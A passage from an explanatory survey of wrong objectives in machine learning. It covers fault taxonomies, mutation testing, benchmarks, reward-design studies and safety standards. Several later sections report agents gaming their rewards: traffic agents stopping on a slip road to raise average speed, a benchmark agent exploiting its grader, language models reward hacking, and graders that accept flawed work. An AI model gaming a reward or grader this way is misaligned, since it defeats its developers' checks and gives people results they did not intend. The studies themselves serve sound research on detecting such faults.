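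When a well-tested library supplies the update rule and calculates the gradients, developers have fewer chances to get these wrong. They still have to decide what the agent observes, what it can do, when an episode ends and what earns reward. As one would expect, many of their faults are in these decisions. Rewards account for 35 of the 112 instances and the setup of the environment for 18. Faults in updating networks, the largest group in 2021, account for only 10.

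This explanation is mostly convincing, but it somewhat overstates the contrast with the earlier study. Nikanjam and colleagues also looked for programs that use frameworks, and Keras-rl and Tensorforce supply ready-made algorithms. The researchers found no reward faults partly because they had decided not to count bad rewards as faults. The two extra question sites may also have contributed some of the new cases, but not the eight suboptimal reward functions, which came from GitHub.

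The 2024 results also show that the usual filters do not remove every problem with an objective. Thomas and colleagues filtered issues, commits and forum questions much as Humbatova and colleagues had, and also required questions to include code. They found 15 suboptimal reward functions among 112 faults, while Humbatova and colleagues' 2020 study had found one wrongly selected loss function among 149 faults from artefacts. A likely reason for the difference is that many networks can use a standard loss, but a new reinforcement learning task usually needs its own reward function.

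The faults were difficult to classify. Two people labelled each artefact independently, and their agreement before discussion was 0.546 on a scale devised by Klaus Krippendorff, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Krippendorff recommends rejecting data below about 0.667. Discussion raised the figure to 0.926, so the counts reflect one team's consensus, and another team could well have reached different counts.

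### Slow learning or an unintended goal

A reward function determines which behaviour earns the most and affects how easily training finds that behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore separates misspecified rewards from sparse ones. A sparse reward may be correct, but the agent receives feedback so rarely that it has little to learn from. Longer training can help an agent with a sparse reward, but it is more likely to make an agent with a misspecified reward better at the unwanted behaviour.

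"Suboptimal reward function" could refer to either problem. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot whose reward encourages movement and penalises vibration and energy use. Developers have to choose the weight of each part by hand, and the researchers warn that these weights "may greatly impact the learning effectiveness". The warning seems to be about slow or unsuccessful learning.

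But the weights also determine what the robot should learn. Suppose its reward is its speed minus *w* times the energy it uses, and it can stand still, walk or gallop. Walking gives a speed of 1 and uses 1 unit of energy, while galloping gives a speed of 2 and uses 4 units.

| Weight on energy | Standing still | Walking | Galloping | Best-paid behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Galloping |
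| *w* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Walking |
| *w* = 2 | 0 | −1 | −6 | Standing still |

If the developers want a robot that walks, only the middle weight works. With *w* = 2, perfect training produces a robot that doesn't move. Its developers might well report on a forum that it isn't learning, even though it has found the behaviour with the highest reward. What developers describe as a learning problem can therefore be a wrong objective.

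Sparse rewards and rewards that need scaling each have their own type, so several common causes of slow learning are already classified elsewhere. "Suboptimal reward function" therefore largely covers the choice of what to reward and how much. Some of its 15 cases are probably wrong objectives in the strict sense, but Thomas and colleagues do not say how many, and they were mainly interested in how well the agent performs.

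Another type fits the missing red-light penalty more closely. A reward function is "not defined for entire range of behaviour" if it does not account for every trajectory, or sequence of states and actions, that the agent might take. The driving agent's reward *d* is mathematically defined for every trip, but it does not account for trips through red lights, and the researchers seem to mean this kind of gap. The type has one instance, from GitHub. An engineer could also have called the same fault a suboptimal reward function, which the 2024 taxonomy also includes.

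Humbatova and colleagues' 2020 taxonomy separated a wrongly selected loss function from a wrongly calculated one. Thomas and colleagues have no type for a reward that departs from its design, so the plus sign in the driving agent's reward is harder to identify. If they didn't discard it as a general programming error, they would probably record it, like the missing penalty, as a suboptimal reward function. Someone who read only that label would not know whether to correct the code or reconsider the design.

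The closest type for the agent that learned to stop for queued cars may be "non-random starting state", which has three instances. It would fit if the simulator started every episode in the same heavy traffic and varying the starting state would have included empty roads. The taxonomy has no type for an environment that leaves out a whole class of situations.

### Two technical faults that change the goal

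Some of the more technical reward faults can also give an agent an unintended goal. One of them involves reward shaping, in which developers add small extra rewards to guide the agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. A common method assigns each state a number called its potential. Ignoring discounting, which is explained below, the extra reward for each step is the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel, and the extra rewards add up to

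potential of the last state − potential of the first state.

If the last state always has a potential of zero, the total shaping reward depends only on where the agent started. The shaping then adds the same amount to every course of action, so it can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points for reaching its charger and nothing for falling down the stairs, and either event ends the episode. Its developers set the potential at 20 minus the distance to the charger in metres. The robot starts 15 metres away, with a potential of 5, and the stairs are 1 metre from the charger, with a potential of 19. The code resets the potential to zero when the robot reaches the charger but, by mistake, not when it falls down the stairs. Reaching the charger then earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 points, and falling earns 0 + 19 − 5 = 14. With the correct reset,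 falling would earn −5.

Thomas and colleagues found two cases in which developers had not fixed the final potential at zero. The robot's new goal is plainly unintended, but a reviewer could find the fault without knowing anything about robots or stairs, because the method's mathematics requires a final potential of zero. In this respect, the fault is more like the 11 types from 2021 than like a forgotten penalty.

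The discount factor, with seven cases, is less clear-cut. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies a future reward by it once for each step the agent has to wait. If an agent can choose between 1 point now and 10 points in 20 steps, a factor of 0.95 makes the later reward worth about 3.6 points, so the agent should wait. A factor of 0.85 makes it worth about 0.4, so the agent should take the single point. Developers often think of the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm and may not realise that it can change which behaviour is best.

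### Rewards among developers' difficulties

In their 2023 study, Morovati and colleagues collected 927 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers, found 870 relevant, and sorted these into 21 kinds of challenge. A question did not have to contain a fault to be included. They then surveyed 65 practitioners of deep reinforcement learning.

Rewards were the most common challenge among respondents (86%), followed by environments (83%). Most respondents also considered the problems with rewards major or critical. In Stack Overflow questions, the most common challenges were instead understanding the theory (28.6%), using a framework's commands (14.8%) and working out how to set up a problem (11.2%). Morovati and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since most of their respondents had worked in the field for at least a year and no longer needed help with the basics.

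They also searched the 100 most popular projects on GitHub for the words "challenge", "difficult" and "complex" and read 254 of the passages they found. None of the commits in this sample mentioned a difficulty with reinforcement learning. This is another sign that people who struggle with rewards leave little trace of it in their code repositories, although developers may use other words when they change a reward function.

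This is strong evidence that rewards are hard to design, but only indirect evidence about unintended goals, because developers can struggle with a reward in many ways. In one of the study's examples, a developer who wanted to train an agent to play the video game Flappy Bird knew what to reward, but didn't know how to get a program to recognise from the screen that the bird had scored a point or died.

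Morovati and colleagues distinguish a challenge, which is any difficulty in completing a task, from a fault, which is a defect or error that leads to a discrepancy between expected and actual results. The distinction is sensible, but it does not justify excluding rewards from a fault taxonomy. Trouble deciding what to reward is a challenge. If the developers then choose *d* and their agent unexpectedly runs red lights, the reward function has caused a discrepancy between expected and actual results.

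### Faults in rewards written by language models

More recent work treats bad rewards as faults without much debate. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, uses the term "reward bugs" for flaws in a reward function that lead to suboptimal behaviour.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) classifies what goes wrong when a large language model writes the reward function. In one of its categories, reward flooding, small rewards for individual steps add up until they outweigh the reward for completing the task. In DoorKey, a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward function that gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so 50 steps were worth a full point. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned it a high reward, but it completed the task in only about 5% of attempts.

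The reward code ran as written and the agent learned to earn the reward it gave, so this is a wrong objective in the strict sense, and it has its own category. The researchers' diagnostic program detects this fault when the reward is high but the success rate is low, and reports it to the language model so that the model can revise the reward function. This works because success in DoorKey is defined independently of the new reward, by whether the agent reaches the goal.

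## Fault benchmarks and mutation testing built on the taxonomies

In mutation testing, engineers plant an artificial fault in a working program and run the tests again. The altered program is a *mutant*, and the tests *kill* it if their results change. Tests that leave many mutants alive would probably miss real faults. A *mutation operator* is a rule for planting one type of fault, such as deleting some of the training data.

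### From fault types to mutation operators

*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) derives 35 mutation operators from real faults: 27 from the 2020 taxonomy, five from Islam et al. and three from Zhang et al. It excludes faults that always cause a crash, because almost any test would reveal them. The tool implements 24 of the operators. Most of the other 11 change the network's layers, which can force further changes elsewhere in the program.

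DeepCrime inserts a fault before training and then trains the network from scratch. Training is partly random, so training the same program twice produces slightly different networks. To account for this, DeepCrime trains 20 originals and 20 mutants and compares their test scores. The tests kill the mutant if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Humbatova and colleagues illustrate the mutation score with the operator that deletes training data. Suppose the training examples reveal a difference once 5% of the data is deleted, but the test set reveals one only once 25% is deleted. If the tool can delete up to 99%, the test set's mutation score is (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05), or about 0.79.

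The score varies with the quality of the tests. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the full test set scored 1.00. The score fell to 0.12 when the researchers kept only the images the network was completely confident about.

### Operators for the loss and the reward

DeepCrime has one mutation operator for the loss function. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 operators from their 2024 taxonomy and implemented eight of them in µPRL. Three of the 15 concern rewards.

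| Tool | Operator | Fault it plants | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCrime | Change loss function | A different ready-made loss | Yes |
| µPRL | Change discount factor | A different weight on future rewards | Yes |
| µPRL | Make reward sparse | Rewards that arrive less often | No |
| µPRL | Change reward scale | Missing or unnecessary scaling | No |

None of these operators reproduces a suboptimal reward function, the most common fault in the 2024 taxonomy. The three reward operators are based on fault types that account for 16 of the taxonomy's 35 reward faults. Only one of the three is implemented, and its fault type accounts for seven.

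Thomas and colleagues implemented only operators that work without custom code for each environment. Even making a reward sparse requires knowing how the environment calculates it. A tool that plants a suboptimal reward would also need to know which parts of the reward matter to the developers. This is probably why they have no operator for suboptimal rewards.

Developers could still write one for their own project. If the driving agent's reward is *d* − 1000*v*, deleting the second term reproduces the missing red-light penalty.

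DeepCrime's loss operator mostly produces obvious failures. On four of the five systems that Humbatova and colleagues tried, its mutants were on average the easiest to detect. In one of these, a speaker-identification system, the original network named the right speaker and the mutant with a different loss did not for about 79% of the training recordings, on average. But a system with a wrong objective can do very well on the measure its developers chose, so detecting these mutants is weak evidence that a test set would expose a wrong objective.

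### Counting failures in µPRL

A test in µPRL is a starting situation. In CartPole, this is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The agent fails if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees.

Thomas and colleagues trained ten original agents and ten mutants for each comparison. They paired each original with a mutant that used the same random seed, so both met the same sequence of starting situations in training. µPRL then decides whether the tests kill the mutant:

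1. It runs both agents in each pair on the tests and counts their successes and failures.
2. It discards any pair in which the original failed more often than the mutant.
3. It applies Fisher's test to each remaining pair. This gives the probability, *p*, of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both agents were equally likely to fail.
4. It counts a pair as killed if *p* is below 0.05, and the whole mutant as killed if at least half the remaining pairs are.

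Here is an invented example with five pairs and 20 tests for each agent:

| Pair | Original: successes / failures | Mutant: successes / failures | *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 / 2 | 11 / 9 | 0.03 | Killed |
| 2 | 19 / 1 | 12 / 8 | 0.02 | Killed |
| 3 | 18 / 2 | 14 / 6 | 0.24 | Not killed |
| 4 | 17 / 3 | 15 / 5 | 0.69 | Not killed |
| 5 | 13 / 7 | 17 / 3 | – | Discarded |

The tests kill the mutant in two of the four remaining pairs, exactly half, so the mutant counts as killed. If pair 5 had been counted, the share would have been two in five and the mutant would have survived. Discarding such pairs makes sense when the aim is to imitate faults, because a planted change sometimes improves an agent by luck.

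The procedure can separate easy tests from hard ones. In LunarLander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, Thomas and colleagues changed the discount factor of agents trained with a common algorithm. A set of easy tests killed the mutant in 10% of pairs, and a set chosen to provoke failures killed it in 67%.

### A wrong objective with a matching test

Both tools' test oracle combines the original system, which they treat as correct, with a measure of success that someone else supplies. Neither tool compares the system or the measure with what the developers wanted.

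Suppose the driving agent's reward is still *d*, with no penalty for red lights, and its developers count a test as a success if the agent covers at least 120 metres in 20 seconds. Someone adds the missing penalty and enters the repaired agent in µPRL as a mutant. Each of the 20 tests has one red light. The original agent runs every light, covers 150 metres and succeeds 20 times. The repaired agent stops, covers 100 metres and fails 20 times. Fisher's test gives a *p* of about one in 70 billion. If the other pairs give the same result, the tests kill the mutant, and µPRL reports the repair as a fault the tests caught.

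If success instead requires stopping at red lights, the original fails all 20 tests and the repaired agent passes them all, so µPRL discards the pair. But the developers can see the problem without a mutant, because their own agent failed every test.

A wrong objective therefore goes unseen if the success measure has the same gap, which could easily happen when one team writes both.

The risk is smaller where the failure conditions are independent of the reward. CartPole's failure conditions refer to the cart and the pole, so an agent that earned a high reward while dropping the pole would still fail. In this respect, µPRL's tests are better than tests based only on reward.

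Tests could miss the fault in the agent that learned to stop for queued cars even if its success measure were perfect. To find hard tests, Thomas and colleagues train a second network on the original training situations to predict failures, then use this network to choose among randomly generated candidates. If the simulator puts cars at every red light, the second network has no failures on empty roads to learn from, and none of the candidates has an empty road.

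DeepCrime has the same limitation outside reinforcement learning. Applied to the hospital network that predicts medical bills instead of patients' needs, it would measure only how well the original and mutated networks predict bills.

### Checking whether benchmark faults are real

Researchers can test their tools on real faults instead of planted ones by using a benchmark, a collection of faulty programs with their corrected versions. Jahangirova and colleagues examined five benchmarks of deep learning faults, containing 490 faults in total. In the revised version of their study, 305 of these were suitable for analysis. The others included duplicates, how-to questions and faults whose original source had disappeared.

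The researchers traced each fault back to its Stack Overflow post or GitHub commit and applied four criteria.

| Criterion | Faults that met it, out of 305 |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the source | 161 (53%) |
| The correction matches the source | 222 (73%) |
| The training data matches the source | 219 (72%) |
| The training data is realistic | 130 (43%) |
| All four | 47 (15%) |

The first version of the study, from December 2024, gave a similar picture, with 58 of 314 faults meeting all four criteria.

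Some mismatches involve the loss function. One developer posted a program with a loss meant for choosing one of several classes. The benchmark's "faulty" version has a loss meant for yes-or-no questions, and 3,557 outputs instead of nine. The people who compiled the benchmark made these changes, so anyone who counts its loss faults could attribute those changes to the developer.

Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the 47 faults that met all four criteria and 43 faults in array shapes, for which they waived the criteria on training data. They reproduced 49 of these 90 faults, or 54%. In the first version, they had reproduced 86 of 165.

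If a fault caused poor performance instead of a crash, they ran the faulty and corrected programs 20 times each. The worst corrected run had to score at least as well as the best faulty run, and the improvement had to be statistically significant. This is a sensible way to rule out luck, but if the score were distance, it would reject the repair of the driving agent, because the repaired agent travels a shorter distance.

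The benchmarks also contain few tasks whose purpose developers might dispute. About three quarters of the faults come from classification tasks. Of the 90 faults that use an established public dataset, 52 use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Developers are unlikely to disagree about what a program that reads digits should do.

### Loss faults among 86 reproducible cases

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* tests whether mutants behave like real faults. It uses 86 reproducible faults from four datasets, three of which are benchmarks that Jahangirova and colleagues had examined. The study trains the faulty, corrected and mutant versions five times each and records how often the corrected version gets each test input right while the faulty version or the mutant gets it wrong.

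Suppose a mutant and a real fault are each trained five times and tested on three inputs. The mutant fails in this way in 5, 3 and 0 of its trainings, and the real fault does so in 4, 1 and 5. The overlap is the sum of the smaller number for each input, 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. *Coupling strength* divides this by the mutant's total of 8, giving 0.63. It measures how far the tests that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. *Behavioural similarity* divides the overlap by the sum of the larger numbers, 5 + 3 + 5 = 13, giving only 0.38, because the mutant behaves normally on an input where the real fault always causes a mistake.

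DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, with ties counted in their favour. The competing mutants came from a tool that alters networks after training. This is good evidence for deriving operators from taxonomies. But the median similarity for DeepCrime's operators was about 0.15 to 0.25, so even the better mutants reproduce only part of a real fault's effects.

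A wrong loss function appears in 20 of the 86 cases in this collection, but is the only fault in just three. Some forum posts are probably counted twice among the 20, because Jahangirova and colleagues found that one of the datasets had taken 34 of its 52 faults from another.

The study classifies each of these faults as "wrong loss function" but does not say what the developer intended, so readers cannot tell whether someone mistyped the intended loss or deliberately chose an unsuitable one. The study's design does make a wrong objective in the strict sense unlikely. All 86 cases are classification tasks. In the cases with loss faults, the faulty and corrected versions differ only in the loss formula. Both learn from the same labels, and the researchers judge both against those labels.

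Most of the 20 are therefore probably poor formulas for an agreed task, like the loss that favoured the useless tumour detector. The hospital's mistake could not be among them, because fixing it would mean replacing bills with a better measure of need, which changes the labels.

An ordinary test can miss even a poor loss function. In one of the three cases with only a loss fault, a network learned from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The faulty version, the corrected version and the mutants all reached 100% accuracy, so the researchers had to compare losses instead. In another case, with faults in the labels and layers, nearly all the examples belonged to one class, and the faulty and corrected versions had identical accuracy and loss.

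The researchers recommend combining several measures, including accuracy, loss, confidence and results for each class. Results for each class would help detect a tumour detector that labels every scan healthy, but they wouldn't help detect that a hospital had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

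## Studies of how engineers design reward functions

Bug reports and benchmarks contain only faults that someone noticed. Some researchers have looked for wrong objectives more directly, by watching engineers write reward functions or by comparing published reward functions with what their designers evidently wanted.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and everyone in the study knew that the reward was supposed to achieve this.

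A reward function in this game consists of four numbers, the points the agent receives per step for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to choose these numbers along with an algorithm and its settings. Each had about an hour and could train agents and watch the results. The designers of the ten best agents would receive a $10 bonus.

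The researchers then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward and compared it with the best behaviour under the true measure, for every placement of the food and water. Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53%) failed in at least one placement. Five failed even when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, the easier arrangement.

One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
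|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Walking to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points, eating for about ten steps earns roughly 10, and walking back thirsty loses 9. The round trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or less if thirst returns on the way to the food, as it usually would. An agent that stays at the water earns about 5 points in the same time, even with brief spells of thirst, so the best strategy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat.

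The participant had ranked the four states from worst to best and assigned numbers to match. Most of the others (83%) reasoned similarly, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

These are wrong objectives in the strict sense, because the program used exactly the numbers the participants chose. They could have entered the true measure, with 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it. But 97% of participants tried to guide the agent with other values.

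The study also tested whether a reward can suit one learning method and fail with another, which the researchers call overfitting. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8, and each time ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy arrangement, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with some standard algorithm. An overfitted reward may express the right goal but be hard for other algorithms to learn from.

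The 53% figure comes from one toy game and a one-hour session, and a reward passed only if it worked in every arrangement. Professional teams have more time, but they rarely have the perfect measure of success that these participants could see on screen.

### Help from a ranking score

Two later studies tested whether a numerical score could help people find better rewards. The score compares how a person and a reward function rank the same examples of behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so this reward ranks it above a parked car, while most people would rank the parked car higher. The four options (safe trip, risky car, parked car, certain crash)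 form six pairs, and the person and the reward disagree only on the risky car and the parked car. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

The researchers then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score, compared with 50% for guessing, and at least 93% of the time with it.

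In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, adjusting eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, where an agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed successfully 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The reported spread implies that one of those five rewards produced nearly perfect landings and the other four almost none. The groups are small, and some agents may have failed because their reward was hard to learn from, so 20% is not the share of objectives that were correct. The participants without the score changed their weights 50 times on average, so they didn't fail for lack of effort.

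### Published rewards that favour a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They proposed eight checks for reward functions, such as whether the reward leaves out anything important and whether it ranks behaviour as people would. They examined ten of the papers in detail. For nine of these, they could compare the reward for a parked car with the reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination.

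Seven of the nine reward functions gave more points to a car that crashed than to one that stayed parked. One of them came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre travelled and 0.05 points for each km/h gained, and deducted 2 points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 points per unit of collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reached 60 km/h, left its lane and crashed halfway would earn 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501 points, while a parked car would earn 0.

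The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the certain crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk of a crash each would allow. One reward, for crossing an intersection, deducted 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and gave 1 for reaching the other side.

| Outcome | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing in 4 seconds | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
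| Staying still for the full 20 seconds | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crash after 2 seconds | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

If *p* is the probability of a successful crossing, driving and staying still earn the same on average when

0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1,

which gives *p* = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. That is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so any car that averaged more than about 110 metres between crashes would score better than one that stayed put. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, though one of the nine was for a racing game.

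The same check shows that the penalty in the reward *d* − 1000*v*, which seemed right for the driving agent earlier, is large enough for an agent that can always stop but too small for one that sometimes fails to. An agent that obeys nine red lights in ten averages 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 850 = 5 points per stretch, while a parked agent earns 0. If the developers would rather keep such a car off the road, the penalty has to exceed 1,050.

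A heavy crash penalty could teach a clumsy agent never to move, which is a possible defence of lenient rewards. Knox and colleagues accept this, but suggest starting with a better-trained agent, or with a small penalty that grows to its proper value during training. They also found no blatant exploitation of the rewards in the driving papers. The researchers behind eight papers described their design process, and all had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. This would tend to remove any reward that visibly produced terrible driving, so the rewards that remained could contain a fault that had not yet caused a failure.

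The checks still require human judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and described checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour as impractical in such a complex domain.

### Misweighting, wrong ontology and wrong scope

For each task in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote a true reward and at least one proxy, a deliberately flawed reward to use in training. They sorted the proxies into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. In *ontological* misspecification, it uses a different measure for the same concept. In *scope* misspecification, it measures the right thing over too small an area or period.

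| Kind | Example for the driving agent | Nearest bug-based category |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | A penalty of only 20 points for running a red light | Suboptimal reward function |
| Wrong ontology | A penalty for each traffic fine instead of each red light run | Suboptimal reward function |
| Wrong scope | A penalty for red lights on main roads only | Reward function not defined for entire range of behaviour |

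These kinds describe how a reward differs from what people want, which the bug-based categories mostly leave out. The hospital network that predicts bills instead of need did not fit well into any category of the 2020 taxonomy, but it is a clear case of wrong ontology. The forgotten red-light penalty is harder to classify. It could be a misweighting with a weight of zero, but Pan and colleagues classify a similar omission, a pandemic policy that ignores political cost, as ontological.

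The bug-based taxonomies handle coding errors better. A plus sign in place of a minus would count as misweighting here, because the reward includes red lights but gives them the wrong weight. The 2020 taxonomy, by contrast, separates a wrong calculation from a wrong selection. The agent that learned to stop for queued cars fits none of the three kinds, because its reward was correct.

### Nine faulty rewards and more capable agents

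Pan and colleagues trained agents of different sizes on nine proxies and measured how they did on the true reward.

| Task | Proxy | Kind | True reward fell in larger models | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
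| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic policy | Political cost ignored | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting | Ontology | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Ontology | Yes | No |

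In the case of average speed, the agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway never had to slow down. Stopping can raise the average speed even though the passenger in the stopped car never reaches their destination. Suppose one car is waiting to join 20 others. If it merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the others drive at 25 and the average rises to 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8.

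Ordinary testing might not have given much warning. In most of the cases measured, the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together across an agent's runs, yet the true reward still dropped as agents improved on the proxy. Longer training, like a larger network, could expose a fault. The Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement seemed harmless as networks grew, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

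The insulin result depends on a debatable choice of true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the researchers count this as a failure because the treatment cost more. A patient who could afford the extra insulin might prefer the "misaligned" treatment.

Recent results on language models are mixed. In one test environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found no visible reward hacking in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, substantial hacking at 7 billion and more at 14 billion. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents. Nearly all of them passed the visible tests, but stronger models did better on hidden tests of the same specification. Even the best models did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

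The two findings are compatible. A weak coding agent may fail the hidden tests because it can't build the whole program, so the gap partly measures lack of skill. Also, Pan and colleagues trained every network on the faulty reward, whereas *SpecBench* compares finished models with different training histories. An exploitable reward doesn't always produce exploitation. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that provoking it with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit was harder than the researchers had expected.

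### Faulty graders for language-model agents

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software or filling in forms. A program or another model grades each attempt, and the grade is the reward. For an article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such tasks. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a top requirement, and one founder said that checking a grader for it takes "many many iterations". *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, describes an agent that exploited the benchmark's grader during training and an added check that stopped it.

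Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, applied mutation testing to graders by altering the correct solution to a task and checking whether the grader accepted it. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to ask three colleagues for their share of a dinner bill. Abrich repeated the last request, so one colleague received it twice, and the grader still gave full marks. Three published training methods would give this run the maximum reward.

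Abrich tested 16 groups of AppWorld tasks in this way. Repeating the last action changed the number of stored records in five groups, and the graders missed the duplicate in two of them. But the graders rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. These results would be expected if designers write down what the agent should do and take for granted what it should leave alone, as the driving team did with red lights. Adding a check on the number of new records fixed the graders for both groups.

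*Veritas* (2026) reports a larger audit, in which researchers confirmed suspected defects by running examples through the graders. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks had a grader that accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In DeepSWE, 36 of 106 graders gave full marks to a software fix with one piece removed. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of 66 graders accepted a corrupted output. The audit compares graders with correct behaviour, not with their design documents, so some of these defects may be coding errors.

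Language-model graders make a different kind of mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such graders with the majority vote of a panel of reference models. The cheaper grader agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the more expensive one agreed 92% of the time. A model trained on either grader could learn to exploit the cases that grader misjudges.

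### How common wrong objectives are

Wrong objectives are easy to find when researchers look for them, but none of these studies estimates how many real projects have one. Pan and colleagues designed their nine proxies to be faulty, so the five failures don't show how often ordinary rewards fail. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code and says that the counts do not estimate prevalence. The review of driving rewards comes closer to an estimate because it included every paper its authors could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Its result of seven out of nine is therefore good evidence about academic driving research up to 2021, but weak evidence about commercial systems.

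The most direct evidence about practice is a survey by Booth and colleagues of 24 people at two large companies and two universities who had designed a reward function in the past year. Seven of them (29%) had seen their agent exploit a loophole in the reward and had changed the reward to remove it. The true proportion could be higher, because some loopholes may have gone unnoticed, or lower, because people who had experienced such problems may have been more likely to respond.

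Twenty-two of the 24 had refined their reward by trial and error. A developer who finds a loophole this way can fix it without filing a bug report, which may be one reason the bug-based taxonomies contain so few clear cases of a wrong objective.

A better estimate would need a random sample of projects and a record of what each team wanted before training began. Even the reward functions can be hard to obtain. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely fully described its reward function and the related settings, and they had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

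## Malfunction and insufficient specification in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Researchers usually study bugs after something has gone wrong, whereas carmakers have to argue that a vehicle is safe before they sell it. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide that work. ISO 26262 covers harm from electronic systems that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers harm that systems can cause without malfunctioning. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI.

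### From hazard to software requirement

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its first edition (2011) defined a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour", where harm means physical injury or damage to people's health.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the method in ISO 26262. Engineers list the hazards, rate the risk of each, and set safety goals to reduce it. They refine each goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and then hardware and software requirements. At each step, they verify the new description against the previous one. Higher risks require more rigorous methods.

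For a conventionally programmed car, the chain might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A malfunction makes the car enter a junction on red |
| Safety goal | The car does not enter a junction on red |
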